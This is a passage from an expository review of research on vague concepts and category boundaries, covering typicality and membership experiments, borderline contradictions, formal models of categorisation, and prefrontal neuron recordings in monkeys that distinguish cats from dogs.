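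Because the students answered every question twice, the results can show whether an even split reflects firm disagreement or individual uncertainty. Students with firm opinions would repeat their answers, while students who answered as if tossing a coin would change half of theirs. In *The Big Book of Concepts*, Gregory Murphy gives the rate of changed answers as 22 percent for intermediate items and under 3 percent for clear ones, in a passage that *Concepts Don't Work That Way* quotes.

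Students with settled opinions would have changed fewer answers, and students answering at random would probably have changed more. Even if each student had an 80 percent chance of accepting an item each time, 32 percent of answers would change on average (0.8 × 0.2 for a yes followed by a no, and the same for a no followed by a yes). So the students seem to have disagreed with one another in fairly stable ways, but also to have wavered. Some of the stability may come from students remembering their first answers.

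Koriat and Sorka (2015) list inconsistency between and within people among the findings that challenge the idea that people categorise by rules. But this inconsistency seems to be stronger evidence against a fixed, sharp boundary that people can consult than against definitions, which may themselves contain vague terms.

### Better and worse even numbers

Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, repeated Rosch's procedure with sport, vehicle, fruit and vegetable, and with four categories that have exact definitions (odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure). People gave graded ratings to all eight. They rated 8 a better example of an even number than 34. In another experiment, people were quicker to confirm that 8 is even than that 34 is.

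Armstrong and colleagues then asked a new group whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. Everyone said that "even number" was all-or-none, but then rated some even numbers as better examples than others.

People rate 8 as a better example of an even number than 34, but nobody who knows the definition thinks that 34 is less even, so graded ratings are not evidence of graded membership. Armstrong and colleagues drew the stronger conclusion that, because ratings are graded for both fruit and plane figures, they reveal nothing about the structure of either concept. Laurence and Margolis think this goes too far. They argue that people may well have a prototype of an even number without believing in degrees of membership. A typical item may just show more of the usual signs of its category. Most people associate grandmothers with white hair and home-made cookies, for example,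 but know that a woman with neither can be one.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested a dual theory, in which a concept has a core that determines membership and a separate procedure for recognising members quickly. The core of EVEN NUMBER would be its definition, and the quick procedure would favour small, familiar numbers. This works for numbers and family relations, but Laurence and Margolis point out that it does not solve the original problem for FURNITURE, because nobody has produced the definition that the core is supposed to contain.

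People rate some odd numbers as better examples than others, even though every whole number is either odd or not, so typicality ratings alone don't show that membership is a matter of degree. McCloskey and Glucksberg relied instead on inconsistent answers. Their students contradicted themselves about whether bookends are furniture, and would be unlikely to do so about whether 34 is even.

Many of the people whom Armstrong and colleagues questioned said that even ordinary categories such as fruit were all-or-none, which counts against the view that membership is graded. A 1995 study by Kalish points the other way. Kalish asked people whether membership in a category was a matter of fact, like whether 349231 is prime, or a matter of opinion, like whether Florida is a good place for a holiday (the examples are Hampton's). Their answers gave no clear sign that people regard categories of living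 things or artefacts as governed by rules. People may not know much about the form of their own concepts, in which case neither survey can settle whether membership is graded.

### Where typicality and membership part

Hampton argues that prototypes determine membership in most everyday categories, though he accepts that they do not determine who is a grandmother or which numbers are prime. If the threshold model is right and both typicality and membership depend on similarity to the prototype, an item that is more typical than another should never be less likely to count as a member.

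McCloskey and Glucksberg's data can be used to test whether typicality predicts membership decisions, because different students made the two kinds of judgment. Across the 482 items, the average typicality rating and the share of yes answers correlated at .89. After Hampton corrected for differences between the category lists, a curve with a threshold predicted the share of yes answers with a correlation of .93. For the 324 disputed items alone, the correlation was .85, which is more impressive because the clear cases could no longer raise it.

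Thirty-six items had acceptance rates more than two standard deviations from what their typicality predicted, when about 22 would be expected by chance. People accepted whales, porpoises and seals as fish less often than predicted, and tomatoes and olives as fruit more often. In the fish category, items with nearly equal typicality had acceptance rates anywhere from 20 to 90 percent.

To find out why typicality ratings and membership decisions sometimes differ, Hampton had twenty University of Chicago students go through the lists again. They marked unfamiliar words, and could say that an item was a member "only technically speaking", or that it technically wasn't one despite appearances. Their answers accounted for the main deviations. People rate unfamiliar things as atypical even when they accept them as members, and they rate things as highly typical when they are merely associated with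 a category, as orange juice is with fruit. Typicality ratings also depend more on an item's appearance, while membership decisions depend more on its underlying nature. A single scale of similarity therefore fits most of the data, but people weigh features differently for the two tasks.

The psychologist Lance Rips argued that people do not classify by similarity. He asked people to imagine a round object halfway in size between the largest quarter (the American coin) and the smallest pizza. Across a set of such pairs, 63 percent put the object in the category that allows more variation, such as pizzas, while 69 percent judged it more similar to the category with a fixed size, such as quarters. Hampton replies that the two categories may just have different thresholds, since a coin must closely resemble other coins while a pizza can vary more. Smith and Sloman later found that categorization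 and similarity judgments differed in this way only when people thought aloud as they decided.

Other experiments by Hampton suggest that similarity can override rules that people know. One described an animal that was born to two zebras but, after a special diet, looked and behaved just like a horse. Only a third of participants said it was really a zebra. People generally accept that parentage determines an animal's species, and most say that a surgically altered dog is still a dog, so participants may have thought that diet could change an animal more deeply than surgery. All this evidence is about what people base their classifications on, not whether the resulting boundaries are sharp.

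### Accepting a contradiction

Theories of vagueness differ on whether a man of middling height can be "tall and not tall". In a 2011 study, Sam Alxatib and Francis Jeffry Pelletier showed 76 people a drawing of five men of different heights, as in a police line-up, and asked them to mark sentences about each man as true, false or "can't tell". For the man of about 180 cm, roughly 45 percent marked "tall and not tall" as true, and slightly more than half accepted "neither tall nor not tall". Far fewer accepted "tall and not tall" for the tallest and shortest men.

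In a similar experiment published the same year, David Ripley showed 149 students a picture of seven circles at different distances from a square. The students rated their agreement with sentences such as "the circle is near the square and it isn't near the square" on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreement was highest for the circles at middle distances, where it averaged about 4, the midpoint of the scale.

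Both results are awkward for epistemicists and supervaluationists, who count "tall and not tall" and "neither tall nor not tall" as false of every man. They can answer that their theories are about truth and that ordinary speakers make mistakes, but then they need to explain why people make these mistakes mainly about borderline cases.

Zadeh's minimum rule explains only part of this pattern. It correctly makes the contradiction truest in the middle of the range, but it also implies that a conjunction can never be truer than its less true half. In Alxatib and Pelletier's results, only about a quarter of people accepted that the 180 cm man was "not tall", while 45 percent accepted that he was "tall and not tall". Some people called both "tall" and "not tall" false but "tall and not tall" true.

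Hampton's threshold model does no better, because it makes the contradiction false on every occasion. People might accept it by changing their standard halfway through the sentence, meaning that the man is tall in one way and not in another. Ripley tried to make this harder by giving some students the sentence "the circle is and isn't near the square", which uses "near" only once, but this made little difference.

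Pablo Cobreros, Paul Égré, Ripley and Robert van Rooij proposed that people apply a word by two standards, one strict and one tolerant. Suppose someone draws the line for "tall" at 180 cm and ignores differences of less than 3 cm. A man is strictly tall if everyone within 3 cm of his height is above the line, and tolerantly tall if at least one such person is. A man of 180 cm is then both tolerantly tall and tolerantly not tall, but strictly neither. On their account, people interpret a statement strictly unless it could never be true that way. They therefore reject "he is tall" for this man but accept "he is tall and not tall", which could only be true on the tolerant standard.

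This account fits the odd combination of answers better than other accounts do. It is also built on a sharp boundary at 180 cm, so someone who accepts a borderline contradiction may still represent the boundary as sharp.

### The order of the questions

If a concept had a fixed boundary, people should switch labels at the same point whichever end they start from. Diana Raffman's explanation of the sorites paradox predicts that they will not, because a person who switches labels becomes inclined to relabel the last few cases too. Raffman and the vision scientists Delwin Lindsey and Angela Brown tested this with a series of colour patches running from blue to green. When people switched from "blue" to "green" and then went back along the series, they kept saying "green" for patches they had just called "blue". This persistence of a label is called hysteresis.

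Égré, Vincent de Gardelle and Ripley looked for the same persistence in 2013, with series from green to blue and from yellow to orange, and found the opposite. People moving from green to blue stopped calling patches "green" at a greener shade than the one at which people moving from blue to green started calling them "green". This happened both when people chose between two colour words and when they said yes or no to a single one. It did not happen when they matched patches to sample colours without using words, which suggests that the order affected how they applied the words, not how the patches looked to them.

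The two findings are compatible because the tasks differed. Raffman's participants had just committed themselves to a new label when they turned back, while those of Égré and colleagues moved steadily away from the clearest example of the old label. In both cases, the direction in which participants were moving shifted the switch in a regular way, so the switch was not a fixed point blurred by noise. Someone who believes in sharp boundaries would have to say that the boundary moves with context, or that people's access to it is biased.

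### How far people differ

Much of the variation in these experiments comes from differences between people. Francis Bellezza asked people to list members of categories twice, a week apart. Agreement was .69 between the same person's two lists, but only .44 between different people's lists.

In 2023, Louis Marti and colleagues estimated how many versions of a common concept people hold. They asked people to judge how similar common animals were to each other (whether a penguin is more like one animal or another, for instance) and what features each had, and did the same for American politicians. They used a statistical method to group people whose answers were more alike than chance would predict, then estimated how many groups exist in the wider population with a method ecologists use to count unseen species. They concluded that there are at least ten to thirty versions of the concepts behind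 even common nouns. People also greatly overestimated how many others shared their answers.

The count depends on how finely the method divides people into groups. Disagreement about similarity also doesn't imply disagreement about membership, since two people may disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a seal and both be certain that it is a bird. Still, the study gives a useful baseline for comparing people with machines, because a language model that differs from the average human answer may be no further from it than one person typically is from another.

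### Sharp answers behind smooth averages

In 1976 Harry Hersh and Alfonso Caramazza measured the degree to which a square counts as "large" by the share of people who said it was, so a square that nine people in ten called large was large to degree 0.9. Under this definition, disagreement between people produces intermediate degrees even if each person is certain. Suppose that ten people have exact cut-offs for "tall" at 171 cm, 172 cm and so on up to 180 cm. Four of them will call a man of 174 cm tall, so he is tall to degree 0.4. Hampton acknowledges that pooled data mix differences between people with uncertainty within each person, but notes that the items that McCloskey and Glucksberg's students disagreed about most were also the ones on which individuals changed their minds most.

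*A Multiple Definitions Model of Classification Into Fuzzy Categories* (Gruenenfelder, 2019) proposes that a single person has many exact definitions of "middle-aged", such as 42 to 54 and 44 to 62. To decide whether a 45-year-old is middle-aged, the person samples several definitions and bases the answer on the share that include 45.

Unlike ordinary fuzzy logic, the model predicts that two conjunctions can differ in truth even when their parts match in degree of truth. Suppose people find 40 and 60 equally good examples of middle age, and 35 a worse one. Any unbroken range that includes 35 and 60 must also include 40, but some ranges include 35 and 40 and stop before 60. "Middle-aged at both 35 and 40" should therefore seem truer than "middle-aged at both 35 and 60". A rule that uses only the parts' degrees of truth, like the minimum rule, must score the two statements equally. Two experiments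 confirmed the prediction, which also follows from Kamp and Partee's way of deriving degrees from acceptable cut-offs.

Gruenenfelder's participants also judged these "both" sentences truer than the less plausible of their two halves, much as Alxatib and Pelletier's participants did with "tall and not tall". This could not happen if people sampled exact definitions, because any definition that includes both ages includes each of them. Gruenenfelder has no satisfactory explanation for the result.

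Most of the membership experiments use forced choice, so participants must answer yes or no and cannot say "unclear". Someone who represents bookends as furniture to degree 0.4 might say yes four times in ten over many occasions. Someone who samples an exact definition of furniture each time, with four in ten of the definitions including bookends, would show the same pattern of answers.

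## Formal models fitted to people's sorting

To find out whether people sort things by similarity or by exact rules, psychologists write each theory as a formula that gives the probability of each possible answer, then check which formula best predicts people's answers. They mostly use invented categories, because then they know every example a participant has seen, which they couldn't know for a familiar category such as furniture.

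Palmeri and Nosofsky (1993), in *Generalizations by Rule Models and Exemplar Models of Category Learning*, had 227 students sort drawings of rockets by home planet. The rockets varied in wing, nose, porthole and tail, and each part had two forms, so each rocket can be written as four digits. Five rockets came from planet A (1112, 1212, 1211, 1121 and 2111) and four from planet B (1122, 2112, 2221 and 2222). Form 1 is more common on planet A, but no single part is enough to tell the planets apart. The students saw each of these nine rockets sixteen times and were told after each answer whether they were right. Then, without feedback, they sorted all sixteen possible rockets, including seven they had never seen.

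Researchers fit a model to people's sorting answers by changing its adjustable numbers, or parameters, until its predictions match the answers as closely as possible. A common measure of fit adds up a penalty for each answer, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that answer. The penalty is 0.22 if the model gave a person's actual answer a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gave that answer a probability of 0.1.

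### The formulas

*Prototype model.* *Recency is sufficient for reconciling categorisation and memory* sets out the usual version, which has three steps:

1. Find the distance from the new item to each category's prototype. This is w₁|x₁ − p₁| + w₂|x₂ − p₂| and so on, where x is the item's value on a feature, p is the prototype's value, and w is the attention that the person pays to the feature.
2. Turn each distance into a similarity, exp(−c × distance). This equals 1 when the distance is zero and falls quickly as the distance grows. The parameter c sets how quickly.
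3. Divide the similarity to A by the sum of the similarities to A and B. The result is the probability of answering A.

If a prototype is the average of a planet's rockets, planet A's is (1.2, 1.4, 1.2, 1.4) and planet B's is (1.75, 1.5, 1.75, 1.75). With equal attention to all four parts, the new rocket 2211 is 2 units from A's prototype and 2.25 from B's. If each unit of distance cuts similarity to a quarter of its value, the predicted probability of answering A is 0.59.

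The best-known *exemplar model* is Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model. It uses the same distance and exponential, but compares the new item with every remembered case and adds up the similarities. Rocket 2211 differs from two of the A rockets in one part, from one in two parts, and from the other two in three parts, so its total similarity to A is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.06 + 0.02 + 0.02, or about 0.59. Its total similarity to B is about 0.38. The probability of answering A is 0.59 divided by 0.97, or 0.61.

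*Capturing human categorization of natural images* writes the prototype and exemplar models as a single formula, differing only in whether the mind stores a category's average or all its known members. *Prototype or Exemplar Representations in the 5/5 Category Learning Task* describes how some versions of the exemplar model also raise each category's total similarity to a power. With a power of 5, the 0.61 becomes 0.90, so a model based entirely on similarity can have a nearly sharp boundary.

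*Rules with exceptions.* In RULEX, short for "rule plus exception", a learner looks for a simple rule and then memorises the cases that break it. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1998) explain it with the same nine items in *A rule-plus-exception model for classifying objects in continuous-dimension spaces*. A learner might adopt the rule that form 1 of the first part means planet A. The rule fails for 2111 and 1122, so the learner stores two partial exceptions: any rocket that fits 2–11, whatever its second part, is from A, and any that fits 1–22 is from B. For a new rocket, the learner checks the exceptions before the rule. Rocket 2211 fits the first exception and goes to A. A learner who had memorised all of 2111 would find no match for 2211, and the rule would send it to B. Palmeri and Nosofsky simulated 5,000 RULEX learners, who answered A for this rocket 60 percent of the time.

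When a feature varies continuously, such as the size of a circle, the rule becomes a cut-off, and a person who slightly misjudges sizes will sometimes put an item on the wrong side of it. Exceptions then extend to similar items, so someone who has memorised a 5 mm circle as an exception will probably treat a 5.1 mm circle the same way.

The better half of the students answered A for rocket 2211 58 percent of the time. The three models gave 0.59, 0.61 and 0.60.

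*Mixtures of exact rules.* A learner who has seen only nine rockets cannot be sure which rule is right. In *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) used Bayes' theorem to work out how an ideal learner would handle this uncertainty. This learner's belief in a rule is proportional to the rule's probability before any evidence multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the rule is correct.

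In their model, a small grammar builds rules out of features, "and" and "or" by a series of random choices. Long rules need more choices, so they start out less probable. The evidence then lowers each rule's probability by a factor of exp(−b × errors), where errors is the number of examples the rule gets wrong and b reflects how far the learner trusts the examples. The short rule "the first part has form 1" gets two of the nine rockets wrong. The longer rule "the first and third parts both have form 1, or the second and fourth do" gets them all right. The short rule starts out tens of thousands of times more probable than the long one. If b is 1, its two errors reduce its probability only about sevenfold, and it remains far more probable. If b is 6, they reduce it about 160,000-fold, and the long rule becomes more probable. Even then the long rule, the most probable of all, has a probability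 of only 0.059, because the rest is spread over a great many other rules.

To classify a new rocket, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the rules that assign it to A. Every rule gives a definite yes or no, but the sum can fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

A Bayesian model of concept learning adds up the probabilities of all the exact ranges that contain a new case, and the result can resemble either a rule or a comparison with examples, depending on the evidence. Suppose that "mild" might mean 18 to 22 degrees, 15 to 25 or 10 to 30, and that all three are equally plausible. Someone calls a day of 20 degrees mild. If this person picked the day at random from all mild days, a temperature of 20 degrees was less likely under the wide ranges, so the narrow range becomes more probable. The probability that 24 degrees is also mild is then 0.375. After three mild days between 18 and 22 degrees,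 it falls to 0.07, and the boundary is almost sharp. A plain exemplar model would instead make 24 degrees more likely to count as mild, because each new mild day adds to the total similarity. Tenenbaum argues in *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* that abstracting a rule and comparing with examples are special cases of one kind of inference. Roger Shepard had shown in 1987 that the exponential decline of similarity with distance, which the exemplar model assumes, can come from averaging over exact regions when the learner does not know their position or size.

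### Sharp rules with a soft edge

Suppose that five cut-offs for "tall" are equally likely: 176, 178, 180, 182 and 184 cm. A man of 177 cm is tall only by the first, so the probability of calling him tall is 0.2. Now suppose that a person has no cut-off, only prototypes of a short man at 170 cm and a tall man at 190 cm, and that similarity equals exp(−0.2 × distance in cm). The same man is 13 cm from the tall prototype and 7 cm from the short one, so his similarities to them are 0.074 and 0.247. The probability of calling him tall is then 0.074 / (0.074 + 0.247), or 0.23.

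| Height | Five exact cut-offs | Two prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| 175 cm | 0 | 0.12 |
| 177 cm | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 179 cm | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 181 cm | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 183 cm | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 185 cm | 1 | 0.88 |

A researcher would need well over a thousand answers about men of 177 cm to tell 0.20 from 0.23 reliably. The columns differ more at 175 and 185 cm, but adding a few rare cut-offs further out can account for this. Exact cut-offs can produce any curve that rises steadily with height, if each cut-off has a weight equal to the amount by which the curve rises there. We therefore can't infer from a soft edge in people's answers whether they store rules or a space of similarities. With a single dimension like height, collecting more yes-or-no answers pooled across people doesn't solve this problem.

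One objection to treating the two columns as equal alternatives is that the first assumes "tall" has a cutoff. Its 0.40 is the probability that a man of 179 cm is above that cutoff, whose position is unknown. If there is no cutoff, there is nothing to be uncertain about, and a theory of uncertainty is the wrong kind of theory. Goodman and colleagues say that their ideal learner is "committed to there being a correct definition for each concept".

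However, they think actual people probably each end up with one rule, or a few, drawn at random in proportion to the rules' probability. Averaged over a large group, the result is the same as if everyone kept track of all the rules, but nobody has to be uncertain about anything. One person uses 178 cm as the cut-off and another uses 182 cm. The cut-offs also don't have to be guesses at a true one. Kamp and Partee's degrees of truth, which are shares of acceptable cut-offs, are calculated with the same sum, and on their view no cut-off is the correct one. The objection therefore counts against one reading of the numbers, but leaves open whether people store cut-offs.

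The two readings might have different implications for how people learn. A learner who believes in a single hidden line should grow surer of it as examples accumulate, as with mild days. Adults have heard "tall" thousands of times and still hesitate over whether a man of 179 cm is tall. Perhaps the examples they hear conflict, or the line moves with the context. Either way, it seems unlikely that adults are slowly closing in on one fixed number.

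*A Factorized Probabilistic Model of the Semantics of Vague Temporal Adverbials* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) models how people use "just", "recently", "some time ago" and "long time ago". It draws on 16,800 ratings of sentences such as "Tom had his birthday recently", covering six kinds of event and seven lengths of time for each. The model first turns the time since the event into a number between 0.5 and 1, which rises within hours for brushing one's teeth and over many months for a holiday. It then uses a bell-shaped curve to score the word by how close that number is to the word's typical value. A month after a holiday, the number is 0.54 and "recently" scores about 0.58, whereas a month after someone brushed their teeth, the number is 1 and "recently" scores practically 0.

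The model uses ten curves, one for each event and one for each word. An alternative model with a separate curve for every pairing uses 24 and predicts no better. Both models' predictions differ from the individual ratings by 0.20 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that error must come from disagreement among the raters, since each model predicts a single rating for all hundred people. The ten-curve model's success is modest evidence that the meaning of "recently" is the same for different events, as theories of combination require.

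Kenneweg and colleagues present their model as an application of Williamson's view that vague words have sharp but unknown boundaries. However, the model's bell curve around a typical value comes from work on prototypes, and the model would fit equally well if no boundary existed. *PAA* (2026), which adds probabilities to a formal logic of time intervals, reports that on data of this kind, a model that assigns exactly one word to each length of time cannot reproduce how speakers split between "just" and "recently" for the same event, whereas smooth overlapping curves fit closely. This is good evidence against a single exact division that all speakers share, but not against a different exact division in each speaker, since those differences would also produce varied answers.

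### Telling the models apart

The models are hard to tell apart using answers averaged over many people. In the rocket experiment, RULEX accounted for 99.1 percent of the variation in the students' average answers, and a network version of the exemplar model accounted for 98.6 percent.

Individual students could sort the seven new rockets in 128 ways, but only 31 occurred, and three of those were common. One matched a rule about the first part exactly, another matched a rule about the third part exactly, and the last fitted similarity to the remembered rockets. RULEX accounted for 68 percent of the variation in how often the patterns occurred, and the exemplar model for 51 percent. RULEX did well on the rule patterns but predicted far too few students with the similarity pattern, while the exemplar model did the reverse. When Palmeri and Nosofsky questioned students afterwards, some described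 rules and others said that they had simply memorised the rockets. The average therefore seems to have combined at least two kinds of people who sorted the rockets differently.

Some pairs of items also help distinguish the models. Rockets 1112 and 1212 differ only in the second part. Planet A's average for that part is closer to form 1, while planet B's is exactly in the middle, so a prototype model must rate 1112 as the better A rocket, whatever attention it gives to each part. But 1112 is one part away from two of the B rockets, while 1212 is at least two parts away from all of them, so an exemplar model can favour 1212. The better learners answered A 90 percent of the time for 1212 and 86 percent for 1112. The gap is small, but it is the opposite of what a prototype model predicts. It does not distinguish exemplar models from rule models, because RULEX, a rule model, predicted 0.89 and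 0.86 for the same two rockets.

Memory for particular items provides another test. If people store only a prototype, they should sort an item they have studied no better than a new one equally close to the prototype. Bowman, Iwashita and Zeithamova (2020) tested this in *Tracking prototype and exemplar representations in the brain across learning*, with 29 people and two invented species of cartoon animal (they also fitted the models to brain scans). In tests during learning, people correctly sorted 83 percent of the animals they had studied but only 77 percent of equally typical new ones. By the final test, the difference was no longer reliable. Rule models predict more specifically that people will remember the exceptions to a rule better than the items that obey it, and Nosofsky and Palmeri report this result from an earlier experiment of theirs.

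Bowman and colleagues also found that the prototype and exemplar models often fit about equally well, as they did for 66 percent of people early in learning. By the end, the prototype model was clearly better for 66 percent. Even someone who relied purely on remembered cases would look much like a prototype user, a difficulty that also arose with Posner and Keele's dot patterns. The design matters too, because Bowman and colleagues chose training animals close to the prototype, which encourages people to form one, while the rocket categories have no good summary.

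Another test is to ask the same person about the same items many times. If people answer by similarity, with a fixed probability of saying yes, their answers on intermediate items should keep changing. Goodman and colleagues cite an experiment by Lamberts in which individuals varied far less from one round to the next than the group averages implied, as if each had settled on a rule. McCloskey and Glucksberg's students changed about a fifth of their answers on intermediate items, so they had no such settled rule for furniture. People may rely more on rules in the laboratory, where they have to sort a few examples correctly within an hour.

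### Combination, and what concepts are made of

Similarity models have trouble with combinations such as "pet fish". Rule models have an advantage here because their rules consist of parts joined by words such as "and" and "or". Steven Piantadosi and colleagues tested this in 2016 by teaching people invented words such as "wudsy", which might mean the tallest object that is either blue or green. They then compared how well models with different basic ingredients fit people's answers. Models with only features, or only similarity to remembered examples, did badly. Models with "and", "or", "not" and "if" did better, and models that also had words like "all" and "some" did best.

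This experiment is part of the case in Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The best game in town*, for reviving Fodor's idea of a language of thought, a system of mental symbols with something like a grammar. They give it six marks:

- it has discrete parts;
- a part stays the same whatever role it fills, as JOHN does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John";
- it applies predicates to subjects;
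- it contains logical words;
- its contents are available for automatic inference;
- its symbols can be abstract, so that one can stand for bottles in general without depicting any shape or colour.

Not every such system needs all six, but they expect the six to occur together, in perception and in infants and animals as well as in adult reasoning. Their version can produce fuzzy boundaries by assigning probabilities to exact rules, as Goodman and colleagues do.

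The evidence is strongest for concepts that experimenters built from logical parts. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues concede that "wudsy" is not like an ordinary word. Models using "and" and "or" succeed with wudsies, but this does not show that people build the concept FURNITURE the same way. Lupyan (2023) goes further in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, arguing that discrete parts, stable roles and logical words poorly describe how people actually think, even if they describe how people ought to think.

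In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* (2024), Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues argued that a concept is a vector, meaning a point in a space of perhaps thousands of dimensions. Its meaning comes from its relations to other points and from what the mind computes with them. On this view, a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin because ROBIN is closer to BIRD in the space. They present this as a way to unify earlier theories, including symbolic ones. They place it at Marr's algorithmic level and do not claim that each number in a vector corresponds to a neuron.

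Some schemes combine two concepts by multiplying their vectors number by number, which is called binding. If the vector for Virginia is multiplied by the one for George Washington, dividing the product by Washington's vector gives back Virginia, his birthplace. The product for Texas and Lyndon Johnson can be added to the same vector. Dividing the sum by Johnson's vector then gives Texas plus some noise. The noise does little harm because long random vectors are almost always unrelated to one another, so it resembles no other word's vector.

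Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object to a close relative of this method because it does not preserve the original parts. The word "John" can be read directly in the sentence "John loves Mary", but recovering it from a product of vectors takes a further calculation. How much this matters depends on whether a thought must contain its parts or only allow the mind to recover them, and people's sorting is unlikely to show which. Piantadosi and colleagues also stress that very simple systems can imitate any computation. If so, people's answers could count against a particular vector scheme, but almost no pattern of answers could count against vectors in general.

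Some vector schemes face a problem with concepts that have fuzzy boundaries. Binding works best when vectors are unrelated, so that the parts do not interfere with one another, but typicality needs related vectors, so that a robin lies near a penguin and a bookend lies somewhere between a chair and a cucumber. Piantadosi and colleagues suggest that the mind might keep one shared vector for each concept and transform it for each task, using one version to judge similarity and another to build thoughts. They say it is still an open question how to preserve similarity while keeping the vectors separate.

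## Recordings from single neurons in monkeys and people

We can't tell from people's answers whether they hesitate over a bookend because their concept of furniture is graded or because its boundary is sharp but keeps moving. Neuroscientists can look for a boundary in the brain by placing a fine electrode beside a neuron, usually in a monkey but occasionally in a person, and counting its electrical pulses. As objects become less like furniture, the firing rate of a neuron that responds to furniture might decline gradually or drop all at once.

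With furniture, though, nobody knows where the drop ought to come. The best-known recordings therefore use categories whose boundary the experimenters drew themselves.

### Cats, dogs and a trained boundary

Freedman, Riesenhuber and colleagues (2001), in *Categorical representation of visual stimuli in the primate prefrontal cortex*, taught two monkeys that had no experience of either animal to tell cats from dogs in pictures. Software made the pictures by blending three kinds of cat, including a cheetah and a housecat, with three breeds of dog in any proportion. A picture counted as a cat if more than half of the blend was cat.

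In each trial, a monkey saw two pictures separated by a one-second pause. It had to release a lever if both pictures belonged to the same category, and otherwise keep holding it. Releasing the lever meant "same" rather than "cat" or "dog", so a neuron that fired differently for cats and dogs was not simply preparing a movement. The monkeys were right about 90 percent of the time, even when the first picture was only 60 percent cat or 60 percent dog.

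Meanwhile the team recorded from 395 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain that helps with following rules. Of these, 253 changed their firing during the first picture or the pause, and 82 of those fired at different overall rates for cats and dogs. One neuron fired more for dogs and responded about as strongly to a picture that was 60 percent dog as to a pure dog.

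To measure how abruptly firing changed at the boundary, the team compared equal steps along the line from cat to dog. A step of 20 points from a pure cat to an 80 percent cat stays within a category, while a step of the same size from a 60 percent cat to a 60 percent dog crosses the boundary. The team divided the average change in firing between categories by the average change within them.

Suppose a neuron fires at 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 pulses per second for six evenly spaced pictures from pure cat to pure dog. Its rate changes by 2 at every step, so the ratio of the change at the boundary to the change within categories is 1, and its firing shows no boundary. A neuron that fires at 11, 9, 7, 4, 2 and 0 changes by 3 at the boundary and by 2 elsewhere, so its ratio is 1.5. If a neuron fired at 10 for every cat and 2 for every dog, the change within categories would be zero and the ratio infinite.

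The average ratio was 1.30 while the picture was on the screen and 1.49 during the pause. Both are reliably above 1, but much closer to the gradual neuron than to the perfect step. They probably understate the jump, because random variation in firing makes a neuron's responses to any two pictures differ, which adds to both changes and pulls the ratio towards 1. When the team averaged over neurons, they found no reliable difference in firing between pure and 60 percent members of the same category. So the neurons as a group showed something like a step, although a typical neuron did not.

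The team then retrained one monkey to divide the same pictures into three groups, each centred on one cat and one dog, and recorded from 103 more neurons. The ratio for the old boundary between cats and dogs was now 1.13 during the picture and 0.96 during the pause, neither reliably different from 1. For the new boundaries it was 1.51 during the pause. Since the pictures were the same, the jump depended on what the monkey had learned.

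These results are good evidence that a brain can represent a fairly sharp boundary after training, but much weaker evidence that it normally does. The team left out the borderline pictures, in which neither animal made up at least 60 percent, because they thought such pictures carried little or no information about category. A change in firing between a 60 percent cat and a 60 percent dog could therefore be an abrupt jump at the halfway point or a gradual change over the 20 points in between. Freedman and colleagues were similarly cautious, describing their result as fitting a "classical" boundary for categories that animals perceive. They thought that more conceptual categories, which can have fuzzy boundaries, were unlikely to behave the same way.

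The cats and dogs differed in many features at once, and the boundary between the two categories depended on a mixture of all these features. A monkey could therefore learn a sharp boundary without learning a list of necessary conditions for being a cat or a dog.

### Pictures with no right answer

Roy, Buschman and Miller (2014), in *PFC Neurons Reflect Categorical Decisions about Ambiguous Stimuli* (PFC is the prefrontal cortex), tested pictures that lay exactly on a category boundary. Two monkeys learned two ways of dividing the same set of pictures, which were blends of two cats and two dogs. A coloured dot at the start of each trial indicated which division applied. Eight of the pictures were exact 50:50 blends. When one of these lay on the boundary in use, it belonged to neither category, and the experimenters gave rewards at random. Such a picture comes close to an absolute borderline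 case, because looking more carefully would not settle where it belongs.

The monkeys put these pictures in each category about half the time, and their choices depended little on the previous trial. Under the other division, some of the same pictures fell well inside a category, and the monkeys sorted those almost perfectly.

Of the 536 prefrontal neurons recorded, 206 distinguished the categories when the pictures were clear. Of these, 141 also fired differently for the same 50:50 picture depending on which category the monkey went on to choose. Of the 141, 98 fired more when the monkey chose the category they had responded to most strongly with clear pictures. If the two preferences were unrelated, we would expect only about half to do this.

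Averaging these neurons' firing rates across trials can also mislead. Suppose a neuron fires at 10 pulses per second for cats and 4 for dogs. On a 50:50 picture, it fires at 10 when the monkey guesses "cat" and at 4 when it guesses "dog". If the monkey makes each guess equally often, the average is 7, which makes the neuron seem to represent the picture as half a cat, although it never fires at 7. Pooling people's yes-or-no answers about bookends creates the same problem.

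Roy and colleagues removed much of this problem by sorting the trials by the monkey's guess. Some of it remains because they still averaged the activity over about twenty trials a day for each category. The neurons might have been fully in a "cat" or "dog" state on each trial, or they might have only leaned toward one.

Activity began to distinguish the categories 124 milliseconds after a clear picture appeared, but only after 291 milliseconds when the monkey was guessing, which suggests that guessing required more processing. The neurons fired about as strongly overall for both kinds of picture, so a weaker response doesn't explain the delay. Another part of the brain may have represented the unclear picture as halfway between the categories, and this may have delayed the category signal in prefrontal neurons. If so, an all-or-none choice could come from a graded concept. The task required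 a choice, so the monkey had no way to report that a picture seemed unclear.

### What temporal cortex adds

Prefrontal cortex gets much of its information about what an object looks like from the inferior temporal cortex, on the lower side of the brain. Freedman and his colleagues compared the two areas in 2003, using the same cat and dog pictures, and concluded that temporal neurons responded more to a picture's appearance and prefrontal neurons more to its category.

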